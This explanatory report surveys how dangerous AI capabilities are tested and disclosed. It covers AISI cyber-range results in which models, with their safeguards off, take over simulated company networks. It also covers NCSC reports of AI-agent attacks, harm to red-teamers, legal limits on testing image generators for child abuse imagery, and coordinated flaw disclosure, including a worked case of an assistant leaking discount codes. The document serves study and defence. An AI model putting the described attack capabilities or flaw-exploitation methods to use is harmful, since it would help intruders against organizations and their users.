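The evidence on hacking has the opposite gap. It shows in detail what models can do alone, but it seldom shows how much they help a person.

AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted it in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that this 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

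Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated. The answer depends on whether the ability in question is finding flaws in software or building attacks that use them. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them about building attacks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

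The evidence was weaker for finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use to organizations searching their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, whose code other AI tools had already searched, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. These reports are compatible, since even a good model will find few flaws in code that other tools have just searched.

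The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that in a harder test in the fall, the consulting firm Booz Allen asked nine leading models to find a flaw in software. Nearly every model did well when the firm had planted the flaw, but all nine scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Because this was a single flaw, the result can't show that models fail at such work in general, and the organizations working with Mythos Preview had already used it to find real flaws. The result does show how much a test with a planted flaw can overstate a model's ability.

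AISI's latest test avoids that problem by using a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

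AISI listed several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. Some of the usual Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems from a better position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Still, the models worked out new techniques for themselves, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

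AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To do that, it would have to compare how people with and without a model do when attacking the same network. A beginner would seem to gain a lot from a model that takes over the network alone, since it leaves him little to do. A skilled criminal could gain a lot or a little. Without the model, he might have given up, or he might have broken in anyway in a week, so that the model saves him time.

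### What attackers actually did

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defense, announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC found that the attackers were using programs that let an AI model run an attack by itself (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security professionals had built these programs for red-teaming. The attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers.

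Mythos Preview did not cause the November attacks. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were catching up so fast that restricting Mythos would soon matter little. The attacks fit that argument only in part, since they succeeded without needing anything close to Mythos's ability.

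The NCSC said the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get, but it also described "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because an attacker's success depends on how many targets he can try as well as how often he succeeds. Suppose a criminal attacks 50 companies a month by hand and gets into one, or 2%. With agents that run mostly unattended, he attacks 1,000 a month. If he still gets into 2%, he breaks into 20. A trial that gave every participant one company to attack would show a 2% success rate with or without agents, and therefore no uplift.

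This seriously limits the usual design, which was built to test whether novices can do something difficult. For crimes that people already know how to commit, researchers should measure how much harm a person can do within a fixed time or budget. The $168 run in AISI's December test is useful for that reason, although AISI did not give the cost of a person doing the same work.

The evidence from real attacks also has weaknesses. Criminals were not randomly assigned to use AI, and some of the attacks would have happened without it. Noisy AI agents may also be easier to notice than careful people. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reported on December 1 that some security firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, but other firms disagreed. It is fairly clear that AI has added to what attackers can do, but not how much.

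The episode also complicates the argument that attack tools mostly help defenders. That may still be true in the long run, but a company has to keep finding and fixing its weak points, while an attacker only has to find a company that has not done so.

### What nobody has tested

The published trials leave out some of the situations that matter most. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its materials, and had them practice the tasks separately. Their results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and complete a whole project. Researchers could test more of this with harmless materials, but at some point a realistic test would amount to rehearsing the crime, so part of the question will have to stay unanswered.

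Trials limited to novices could also miss a larger effect on people with some university training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that these people may gain more because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They also start with a higher success rate, so even a small relative increase could mean many more successes.

In biology, no laboratory trial as large as Active Site's has yet reported on a 2026 model. Reflection said in November that its own laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage. In hacking, AISI's December test had no active defenders, human or AI, and no person steering the agent. An experienced attacker might rescue an agent that gets stuck, while an alert defender might stop one that would otherwise succeed. Nobody can tell from the present results which effect is larger.

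### How quickly a negative result goes out of date

When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower simulation in April, AISI cautioned that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By June, as Epoch AI noted, a later version had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace.

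If abilities double every 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 in half a year. Studies commonly take six months to reach print, and by then the models they describe have only about 40% of the measured ability of the newest ones. Hong and colleagues published their study almost six months after the last laboratory session. The doubling time comes from hacking tests and may not apply to biology, but the models the study's participants used were already out of date when it was published.

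Findings that something has not happened in the real world can go out of date even faster. In May 2026 Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) summed up a common view among security professionals. On September 22, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3 he reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not seen one. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a rise that it dated to September. Attacks had been increasing while people accurately reported that they had not seen an increase. Investigators need time to notice an attack, work out how it happened and compare it with others, so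 a lack of known attacks is at best evidence about the situation some months earlier.

The May judgment about Mythos was a poor guide to whether AI would soon make hacking worse. It was not exactly wrong, since the attacks that followed mostly used cheaper models.

In biology, a negative result may stay valid longer, because manual skill and equipment improve more slowly than software. An early RAND study, which the designers of the threshold framework describe, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with internet access alone and others with an AI model as well. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study used models from summer 2023, and by mid-2025 models were giving novices the large gains on computer tasks that Zhang and colleagues measured. The tasks differed, so one study does not refute the other, but nobody should cite the RAND result as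 evidence about current models. The 2025 laboratory result is becoming outdated too, and the corrected advice that Rodriguez and colleagues got from a 2026 model is a reason to repeat the trial before relying on the 2025 result.

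## Harm to testers, and material the law forbids anyone to make

Red-teaming can harm testers even when it harms no one else. To find out whether a chatbot will write racial abuse, a tester usually has to ask for it and read the answer. Testers also face a legal risk with sexual images of children, since getting a model to produce one may be a crime.

### What the work does to people

In *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) described a red-teamer's work as taking on the role of a harasser or a terrorist, planning how that person would get the model to help, and judging the output. A more successful attack leaves the tester with worse material to read. Gillespie and colleagues were concerned about moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code, but noted that little research existed on how red-teaming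 affects people.

There is still little evidence on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated online content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22, in the summer of 2023. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming, and most of those did other content work too, so the study cannot isolate the effects of red-teaming.

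*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier findings and reports no new data. Red-teamers in earlier research described nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts, and some felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. However, people who red-teamed a model for Anthropic felt positive about the task. The paper also cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real, but the signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes it plausible that playing an attacker is stressful, but gives no reason to think the stress lasts. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research worked on all three of these papers, so their warnings are not independent.

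*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of how red-teaming affects testers. Its 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on. They spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice, and judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the session.

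Distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 people would have ended the task more distressed than they began. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and thought slightly less well of their own group, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions, such as a pounding heart or shame, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others like them.

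The study had no comparison group doing an equally tiring but harmless task, so some of the distress may have come from effort and frustration. Participants filled in the second questionnaire straight after the task, so it cannot show how long the effects lasted, although no participant later reported sustained distress. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a company that doesn't screen its testers might see worse reactions.

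Working conditions can add to the strain. Ren and colleagues conducted interviews in China, and most of the companies described to them offered no formal psychological support. One man said he and his coworkers had to look after their own mental health. Red-teamers were often students, interns or recent graduates, who are poorly placed to complain.

### How red-teamers differ from moderators

Few studies have looked at red-teamers, so people who worry about harm to them rely heavily on research about content moderators, who decide what social media platforms should remove. Moderators have reported insomnia, depression, anxiety and intrusive memories of what they saw, and several have sued their employers. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed.

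Red-teaming differs from content moderation in ways that could make it easier or harder to bear. A moderator may have to view thousands of images or videos a day, many of them records of real suffering, and cannot choose what comes next. A red-teamer generally sees less, knows that a machine made it, and can often steer away from a subject. But the red-teamer also thought of the material, asked for it and kept trying until it appeared. The moderators' rates of illness therefore cannot serve as an estimate for red-teamers, but they are a good reason to measure red-teamers' health over months, which none of these studies did.

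### Protections and the evidence for them

| Protection | How it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse a topic or stop | Testers avoid what they find hardest | One of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants stopped early, but they did not compare people with and without this right |
| Rotation between topics | Nobody spends months on the worst material | Research on social workers recommends varied caseloads |
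| Counseling | Distressed testers get treatment early | In one study, moderators with access to services were less distressed, but using the services made no significant difference |
| Support from colleagues | Testers can talk to people who know the work | In the same study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed |
| Secure pay and health insurance | Testers can afford to stop or seek treatment | One contract moderator had to ask full-time staff for money to see her psychiatrist |
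| Blurring, muting and automated first review | Testers see less, or see it less vividly | Researchers have studied such tools mainly for images and video, and they help less with text |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from other occupations. The result on counseling is also easy to misread, because the most distressed moderators may be the most likely to seek it, which would hide any benefit. Other moderators avoid counseling because they fear that the counselor will report them to their employer or be traumatized by what they describe. The organizers of the 2023 DEF CON red-teaming event took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may need help and not ask for it.

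A right to refuse does little for testers who would lose income by using it, so Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped. Refusal can also shift the work to someone else. A woman at a Chinese technology company told Ren and colleagues that men on her red team had once handled much of the AI-generated pornography. After some of the men complained about its effects on them, managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account, but it shows why a company should also track who takes on the work that others refuse.

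Pendse and colleagues also suggest borrowing from actors, who use routines to step out of disturbing roles. A red-teamer could keep a separate user account for playing attackers, close it after each session and talk the experience over with colleagues. Nobody has tested this with red-teamers, but it is easy to do. Warnings are also easy to give. The organizers of a student project on image generators, described in *Going PLACES* (2026), gave them in person and provided a list of places to find psychological support.

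### Whether automation removes the harm

Automated red-teaming uses one program to write the attacks and another to grade the answers. This spares people from playing the attacker, which content moderators never had to do, but people may still have to read the output.

Suppose a tester working by hand reads 50 harmful answers a day, while an automated system produces 10,000 and its grader flags 2% of them as uncertain. If people have to settle those cases, they must read 200 answers a day, four times as many. A larger share of what they read may also be complex and sensitive. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes this happening as routine labeling was automated, and Pendse and colleagues expect the same in red-teaming. Someone also has to train the grader. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees compared this to the chicken and the egg, because people must first label large amounts of harmful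 content to build the tools that are supposed to protect them from it.

Automation therefore moves some of the harm, but a developer can limit how much. Reading a random sample of 100 of the 200 doubtful answers would show how often the grader is wrong about them, to within about ten percentage points, and a rougher estimate would take fewer. Eleven of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones they had, which some called inaccurate. Models have improved a good deal since then, so graders should now leave fewer doubtful cases. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will use automation to justify spending less on the people who remain.

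### When a successful test is a crime

A developer can measure how often its model writes racial abuse by prompting it many times and counting the abusive responses, but it cannot lawfully do the same with sexual images of children. In Britain it is illegal to make or possess such images even if the child is entirely invented, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Most companies have therefore relied on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods".

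A developer can run several lawful checks. It can compare its training images with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones, which child protection organizations maintain, but this misses images that nobody has catalogued. The developer can also disconnect the image generator and test whether a filter blocks requests. This can't produce anything illegal, but it doesn't show what the generator would do if someone removed the filter. If the model is supposed to refuse all nudity, the developer can test that rule with requests for imaginary adults. A model that fails clearly needs repair, and one that passes is less likely to produce the illegal material. This test doesn't help much with a model meant to produce sexual images of adults, because the developer still has to find out whether it refuses to produce them of children.

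People are using AI tools to make child sexual abuse images. AISI cites a report in which the Internet Watch Foundation found 3,512 AI-generated images of this kind on one dark-web forum in one month. Some such images use a real child's likeness. The law stops developers who try to obey it from testing their safeguards by attempting to generate this material, while offenders make the same attempts anyway.

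US federal law also makes it a crime to produce or knowingly possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children. Someone charged with possession has a defense if he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defense protects a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is little use to a tester who set out to make one, because it does not apply to a charge of production. A company's safe harbor for testers would not prevent prosecution either.

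### Britain's authorized testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed to let selected organizations run these tests. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that a minister would authorize each tester, who would then have a defense against specified offenses committed during testing. The minister could attach conditions, change or withdraw the authorization, and charge fees to cover the cost of supervision. A tester who broke the conditions could be charged with a new offense punishable by a fine. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to a letter from the minister Lord Hanson, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, it covers advice on how to groom children too, so it applies to chatbots as well as image generators.

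The bill containing the scheme became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on April 29, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only certain provisions took effect on June 29. The testing defense also depends on regulations that ministers have to write and Parliament has to approve. The Act does not itself authorize any tester, so an organization that began testing before the regulations were in force would have no protection from the scheme.

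Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes, adapts or possesses a program for creating sexual images of children can also go to prison for up to five years. In August 2026, the official text marked this offense as not yet in force. OpenAI has trained gpt-oss toward harm in biology and hacking for research. Once the offense is in force, a developer that did the same with an image generator and sexual images of children could be committing a crime, even if the generator never produced an image.

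A researcher might argue that the Act's defense for acts done to prevent or investigate crime covers the work, but would have to prove this after being charged. An authorized tester would know beforehand what is allowed. The regulations should therefore state whether authorized testers may alter an open-weight model or only test it as released.

### For and against an exemption

The government argues mainly that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail, or whether a repair has worked, without trying to get past them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) supports the change for the same reason. The foundation has an interest in the scheme because it would probably be an authorized tester, but it also has unusual experience handling the material.

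A successful test, however, creates an image the law exists to prevent. That image could leak, and someone with a sexual interest in children might apply for the testing job. If a tester used a real child's likeness, that child would be a bystander too young to consent. AISI acknowledges that testing before release also does little to stop people who later alter an open-weight model on their own computers.

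Good conditions could answer most of these objections. Testers need very little of the material, because they can stop after one success, which is enough to show that a safeguard has failed. To test the repair, they need many attempts, but those attempts produce nothing illegal if the repair works. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. The regulations could forbid the use of any real child's likeness, require isolated machines and background checks, and require software to delete each image after recording the result. Software cannot yet recognize such images reliably, so a person will sometimes have to look, and that person should be trained for it and have the protections described above.

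Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government's promise of "strict mandatory operational safeguards". AISI and the Home Office planned to develop these with companies, child safety groups, the police and academics, and to cover researchers' well-being.

There is good reason to authorize only a few testers. A safe harbor relies on judging a tester's conduct after the test, and by then an impostor would already have the images. The drawback is that an independent researcher with a good idea will have to bring it to an authorized organization.

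Developers authorized to test their own models may not look hard for problems, and the scheme also leaves them free not to test at all. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. If every developer had to run its own tests, far more people would be making and handling the material. The government could avoid this by requiring developers to submit their image generators to an authorized charity or public body, which would run the tests and report the results.

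## Whom to tell, when, and how much

An authorized tester in Britain would know where to send a result, but most people who find a flaw in an AI system don't. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, flaws are either "emailed discreetly to the developer never to be seen again" or announced on social media to shame the company. A lost email leaves users exposed, and a public post may alert attackers to the flaw before anyone can fix it. Software companies and the people who probe their products used to fight over the same choice, but over about 30 years they settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure.

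### How it works in software

Suppose a researcher finds a way to log in to a web shop without a password.

1. She reports it privately to the company that makes the shop's software. If she can't find the right person there, she can go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The company reproduces the problem and rates its severity, usually on a standard scale.
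3. The two sides agree on a date for publication, often 90 days away, and the company writes a fix.
4. If other companies' products contain the same code, the coordinator warns them and asks them to keep to the same date.
5. The company releases the fix. A public notice gives the flaw a catalog number and lists the affected versions, so that anyone running the software can check whether to update.
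6. If the company has done nothing by the agreed date, the researcher may publish anyway.

The last step gives a slow company a reason to act. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that US regulators now require makers of medical devices to run such a process, and a recent EU law requires the same of software manufacturers. They also explain why the process needs substantial changes before it can work for AI.

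### Why AI flaws fit it badly

The software catalog covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to read secret data, tamper with a system or shut it down. That excludes a hiring model's tendency to rank women lower. Even a flaw that helps attackers may be left out. When a security firm found a way past a malware detector that used machine learning, CERT/CC issued a notice, but the flaw never got a catalog number.

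A broken login page fails every time, whereas a model fails some of the time and everyone expects it to. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one message that slips past it, but a simple recipe for getting any message through is well worth reporting. Many reports fall between these extremes. Twenty biased answers could reveal a real bias, or the reporter could have picked them out of thousands. The company may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. It may also change the model without telling anyone, so a reported flaw can disappear within days without anyone outside knowing why.

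One flaw can affect many companies, because an attack that works on one model often works on other companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimated that a conscientious researcher might need to tell a dozen organizations and spend a day or more filling in forms. The companies would also have to agree on when to disclose the flaw, because one that repairs its model early and explains what it changed may show attackers how to exploit the others.

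There may be no complete fix to wait for before disclosing a flaw. A developer can retrain a model so that the flaw appears less often, but the next version may bring it back. With an open-weight model, old copies stay in use even after a corrected version is released. Ordinary software has this problem to some extent because many people are slow to update, but most of them have no reason to prefer the faulty version, whereas someone may keep an old model because its safeguards are weak.

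### Proposals for AI

Cattell and colleagues proposed changing what counts as a reportable problem. Each developer would publish a detailed model card, a document describing its system's purpose and known limits. A flaw would be any unexpected behavior that conflicts with the card. The person reporting it would submit inputs and the outputs the system should not have given. The developer would check that the examples support the claim, then decide whether they violate the card.

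If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could look at confidential data that the developer would not show the reporter, which would help settle the statistical disputes. Once a flaw was accepted, software would keep testing later versions for it.

The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card, so if a company promises little, few behaviors will count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues found the card for one of Mistral's models too sparse for their process. They suggested that a purpose missing from the card should still count once enough people use the model for it, but they did not settle how many. Companies would also have to volunteer for a panel that might rule against them.

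*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that focuses on getting reports to the right people. Researchers would fill in a standard form with the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it appears. Many companies offered only an email address for reports. Under the proposal, every developer would run a disclosure program that accepts anonymous reports, covers more than security holes, lets the reporter follow the repair and includes a safe harbor.

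A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass each report to everyone who could help, which might include suppliers of training data, sites that host the model, makers of apps built on it and government agencies. The public might learn of it after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle companies' requests for more time. This coordinating role is the most useful part of the proposal, because no single developer can set a disclosure date for its competitors.

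The latest proposal, *FLARE-AI*, is a working tool. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by surveying 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only two of the forms included that question.

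The survey also shows that a flaw may not clearly fit any developer's reporting form. Three of the four developer forms were for security vulnerabilities, and the fourth was for safety incidents. Suppose a chatbot gives worse travel advice in Welsh than in English, but nobody has attacked it and nobody has yet been stranded. None of the forms was clearly meant for this kind of flaw. FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw and can prepare one report for many recipients.

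### One flaw goes through the form

A shopper asks a toy shop's AI assistant to write a birthday greeting, and the greeting includes a discount code meant for another customer. She repeats the request in 80 new conversations and gets a code in 12. At a second toy shop, whose assistant runs on a different company's model, she gets a code in 4 of 80 conversations.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions.

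- Has the flaw already caused harm? She knows of nobody who has used a leaked code, so she answers no.
- Could someone with bad intent use it? Yes, because a thief could collect codes and spend them.
- Does it involve sexual images of children? No. If she had answered yes, the form would have directed her to the proper authorities and refused the report, since even sending the evidence could be a crime.

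These answers determine which questions come next. The shopper has to fill in only six fields, though the form can have as many as 30. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. The shopper is unlikely to know the version. People who tried early prototypes complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, so the designers added one.

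She describes the problem, copies in her request and adds the two counts. The counts matter because a developer who tried the request only five times would have a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The form lists the relevant company policies and suggested recipients, such as the two model developers, a coordinator and an incident database. She then downloads the report and chooses who should get it. The site keeps no copy by default.

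She should also write to the shops, because they can cut off their assistants' access to the codes the same afternoon, whereas the developers may need weeks to change their models.

In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues described FLARE-AI as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations, so for now the shopper would probably have to send some copies of her report herself. The tool connects to CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff there review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue catalog numbers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that does not oblige them to act on the reports they receive. Neither announcement gives the number of reports received, so it is too early to say whether the tool gets flaws fixed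 faster.

### When publication does more good than harm

Publishing a flaw prevents harm if it speeds up a fix or lets people protect themselves. It causes harm by enabling attackers who would not have found the flaw on their own. Attackers who already know about the flaw learn nothing new, so the harm they do counts only in favor of publishing.

Suppose many shops use the faulty model, and thieves who have found the flaw steal two codes a day. A public warning that includes the method would lead other thieves to steal 50 more a day, while one that leaves it out would lead to only one extra theft every two days. Either warning would prompt a quarter of the shops to remove their codes, which would prevent a quarter of the thefts.

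A developer that hosts the model can fix the flaw for everyone. We assume this takes seven days, or four if the method is public and customers are complaining. If the model is open-weight, we assume the shops keep using their old copies for a year.

| Choice | Codes stolen, hosted model | Codes stolen, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only the developer | 7 × 2 = 14 | 365 × 2 = 730 |
| Also publish a warning without the method | 7 × 2.5 × 0.75 ≈ 13 | 365 × 2.5 × 0.75 ≈ 684 |
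| Publish the method at once | 4 × 52 × 0.75 = 156 | 365 × 52 × 0.75 = 14,235 |

For the hosted model, the shopper should tell the developer and wait. A warning makes hardly any difference in a week, and publishing the method causes 11 times as many thefts. But if the developer ignores her, thieves go on stealing two codes a day, and by day 78 the total reaches the 156 that immediate publication would have caused. After that, staying silent leads to more thefts than publishing immediately would have. The real custom of 90 days doesn't come from a calculation like this, but it follows the same reasoning, because it gives a company time to repair the flaw without letting the company keep it secret indefinitely.

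A 90-day wait helps little with the open-weight model. If she publishes the method on day 90, thieves still have 275 days to use it, and the total is about 10,900. She does better to publish a warning and withhold the method while many people still use the old copies. With these figures, a warning is worthwhile if it increases attempted thefts by less than a third, because 4/3 × 3/4 = 1.

The results depend mostly on how many attackers already know about the flaw. Suppose the two figures are reversed, so thieves already steal 50 codes a day and publishing the method would add only two. For the hosted model, telling only the developer would then lead to 7 × 50 = 350 stolen codes, while publishing at once would still lead to 156. For the open-weight model, publishing would also become better than silence, with 14,235 codes stolen instead of 18,250.

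A tester rarely knows how many other people have found the same trick. She can ask the developer to search its logs for it, and she can check the forums where people trade such tricks. If several testers have found it independently, attackers probably have too. AI tools that search for flaws will tend to make this more common, so waits before disclosure that made sense a few years ago may now be too long.

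In 2022, Anthropic published 38,961 attacks on its own models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Deep Ganguli and his colleagues hoped that releasing the data would help the field develop shared standards for red-teaming. People recruited online wrote the attacks, typing whatever they thought might work, and the targets were research models that the public could not use. The data therefore gave attackers little they could not have thought of themselves, and it gave other researchers a large collection of a kind that companies seldom shared. On balance the decision looks sound, despite the risk that someone would train a harmful model on the data, mainly because the models were weak and inaccessible. So it would be a poor precedent for publishing attacks that make a current AI agent break into computers.

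### How much to say, and to whom

A tester can also publish part of what she knows. There are roughly four levels of detail.

| Level | What she might say about the toy shops | What a reader can do with it | Who should have it before a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some shopping assistants leak discount codes | Take precautions, or start looking for the flaw | The public, if a warning would help |
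| Severity | One assistant leaked a code in about one greeting in seven | Decide how urgently to act | Businesses that use the models, and government agencies |
| Example | A greeting with the code blacked out | Search their own records for the same problem | Businesses that can check their own systems |
| Method | The exact request and the settings | Reproduce the flaw and test a repair | The developers and one coordinator |

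An example of a chatbot failure can easily serve as instructions for reproducing it. A description of an ordinary software flaw usually leaves an attacker with some programming to do, but anyone can copy a prompt into a chat window. An example meant for a wide audience should therefore show the model's output but omit the tester's prompt.

Sending the method to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. A tool that sends a full report to everyone affected saves the reporter a day of work but creates this risk. Longpre and colleagues accept that such systems could attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. It would be safer to send the method only to those who have to reproduce the flaw, and a shorter report to everyone else.

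A leak in October 2026 showed how disruptive even early word of a flaw can be. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that fixes came out on October 21. Word of the flaws had leaked before then, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites were repaired. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

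The leak therefore did harm even before anyone knew of a large attack. By October 26 attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of widespread attacks. The fixes and closures may have worked, or five days may have been too short a time to notice such attacks. The case suggests that a tester should treat the existence of a serious flaw as sensitive until a fix is nearly ready, because once attackers know where to look, AI can help them work out the remaining details.

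Once a tester has confirmed that the fix to a hosted model works, she can usually publish everything. If the same method still works on another company's model, she should withhold the method a while longer and publish only that the flaw existed and how serious it was.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

A tester with an ordinary account can decide for herself when to publish. Evaluators who work inside a company see much more but agree to limits on what they can publish.

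On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given staff at METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can see this material and publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

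Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

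Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing material could help other developers move faster. White repeated METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the previous period, and said the company broadly agrees with the report. White also conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by December 11.

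Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. METR was warning about the speed of AI development, and publishing techniques that speed it up would make the problem worse. That is a reason not to tell competitors, but it applies much less to a committee that promises secrecy. The committee could leak, though six people from METR have already seen the evidence. The redactions also have no end date, unlike a 90-day delay, so without a compromise like this outsiders may never be able to check the work.

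The terms are still better than those METR accepted earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw at any time and redact any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

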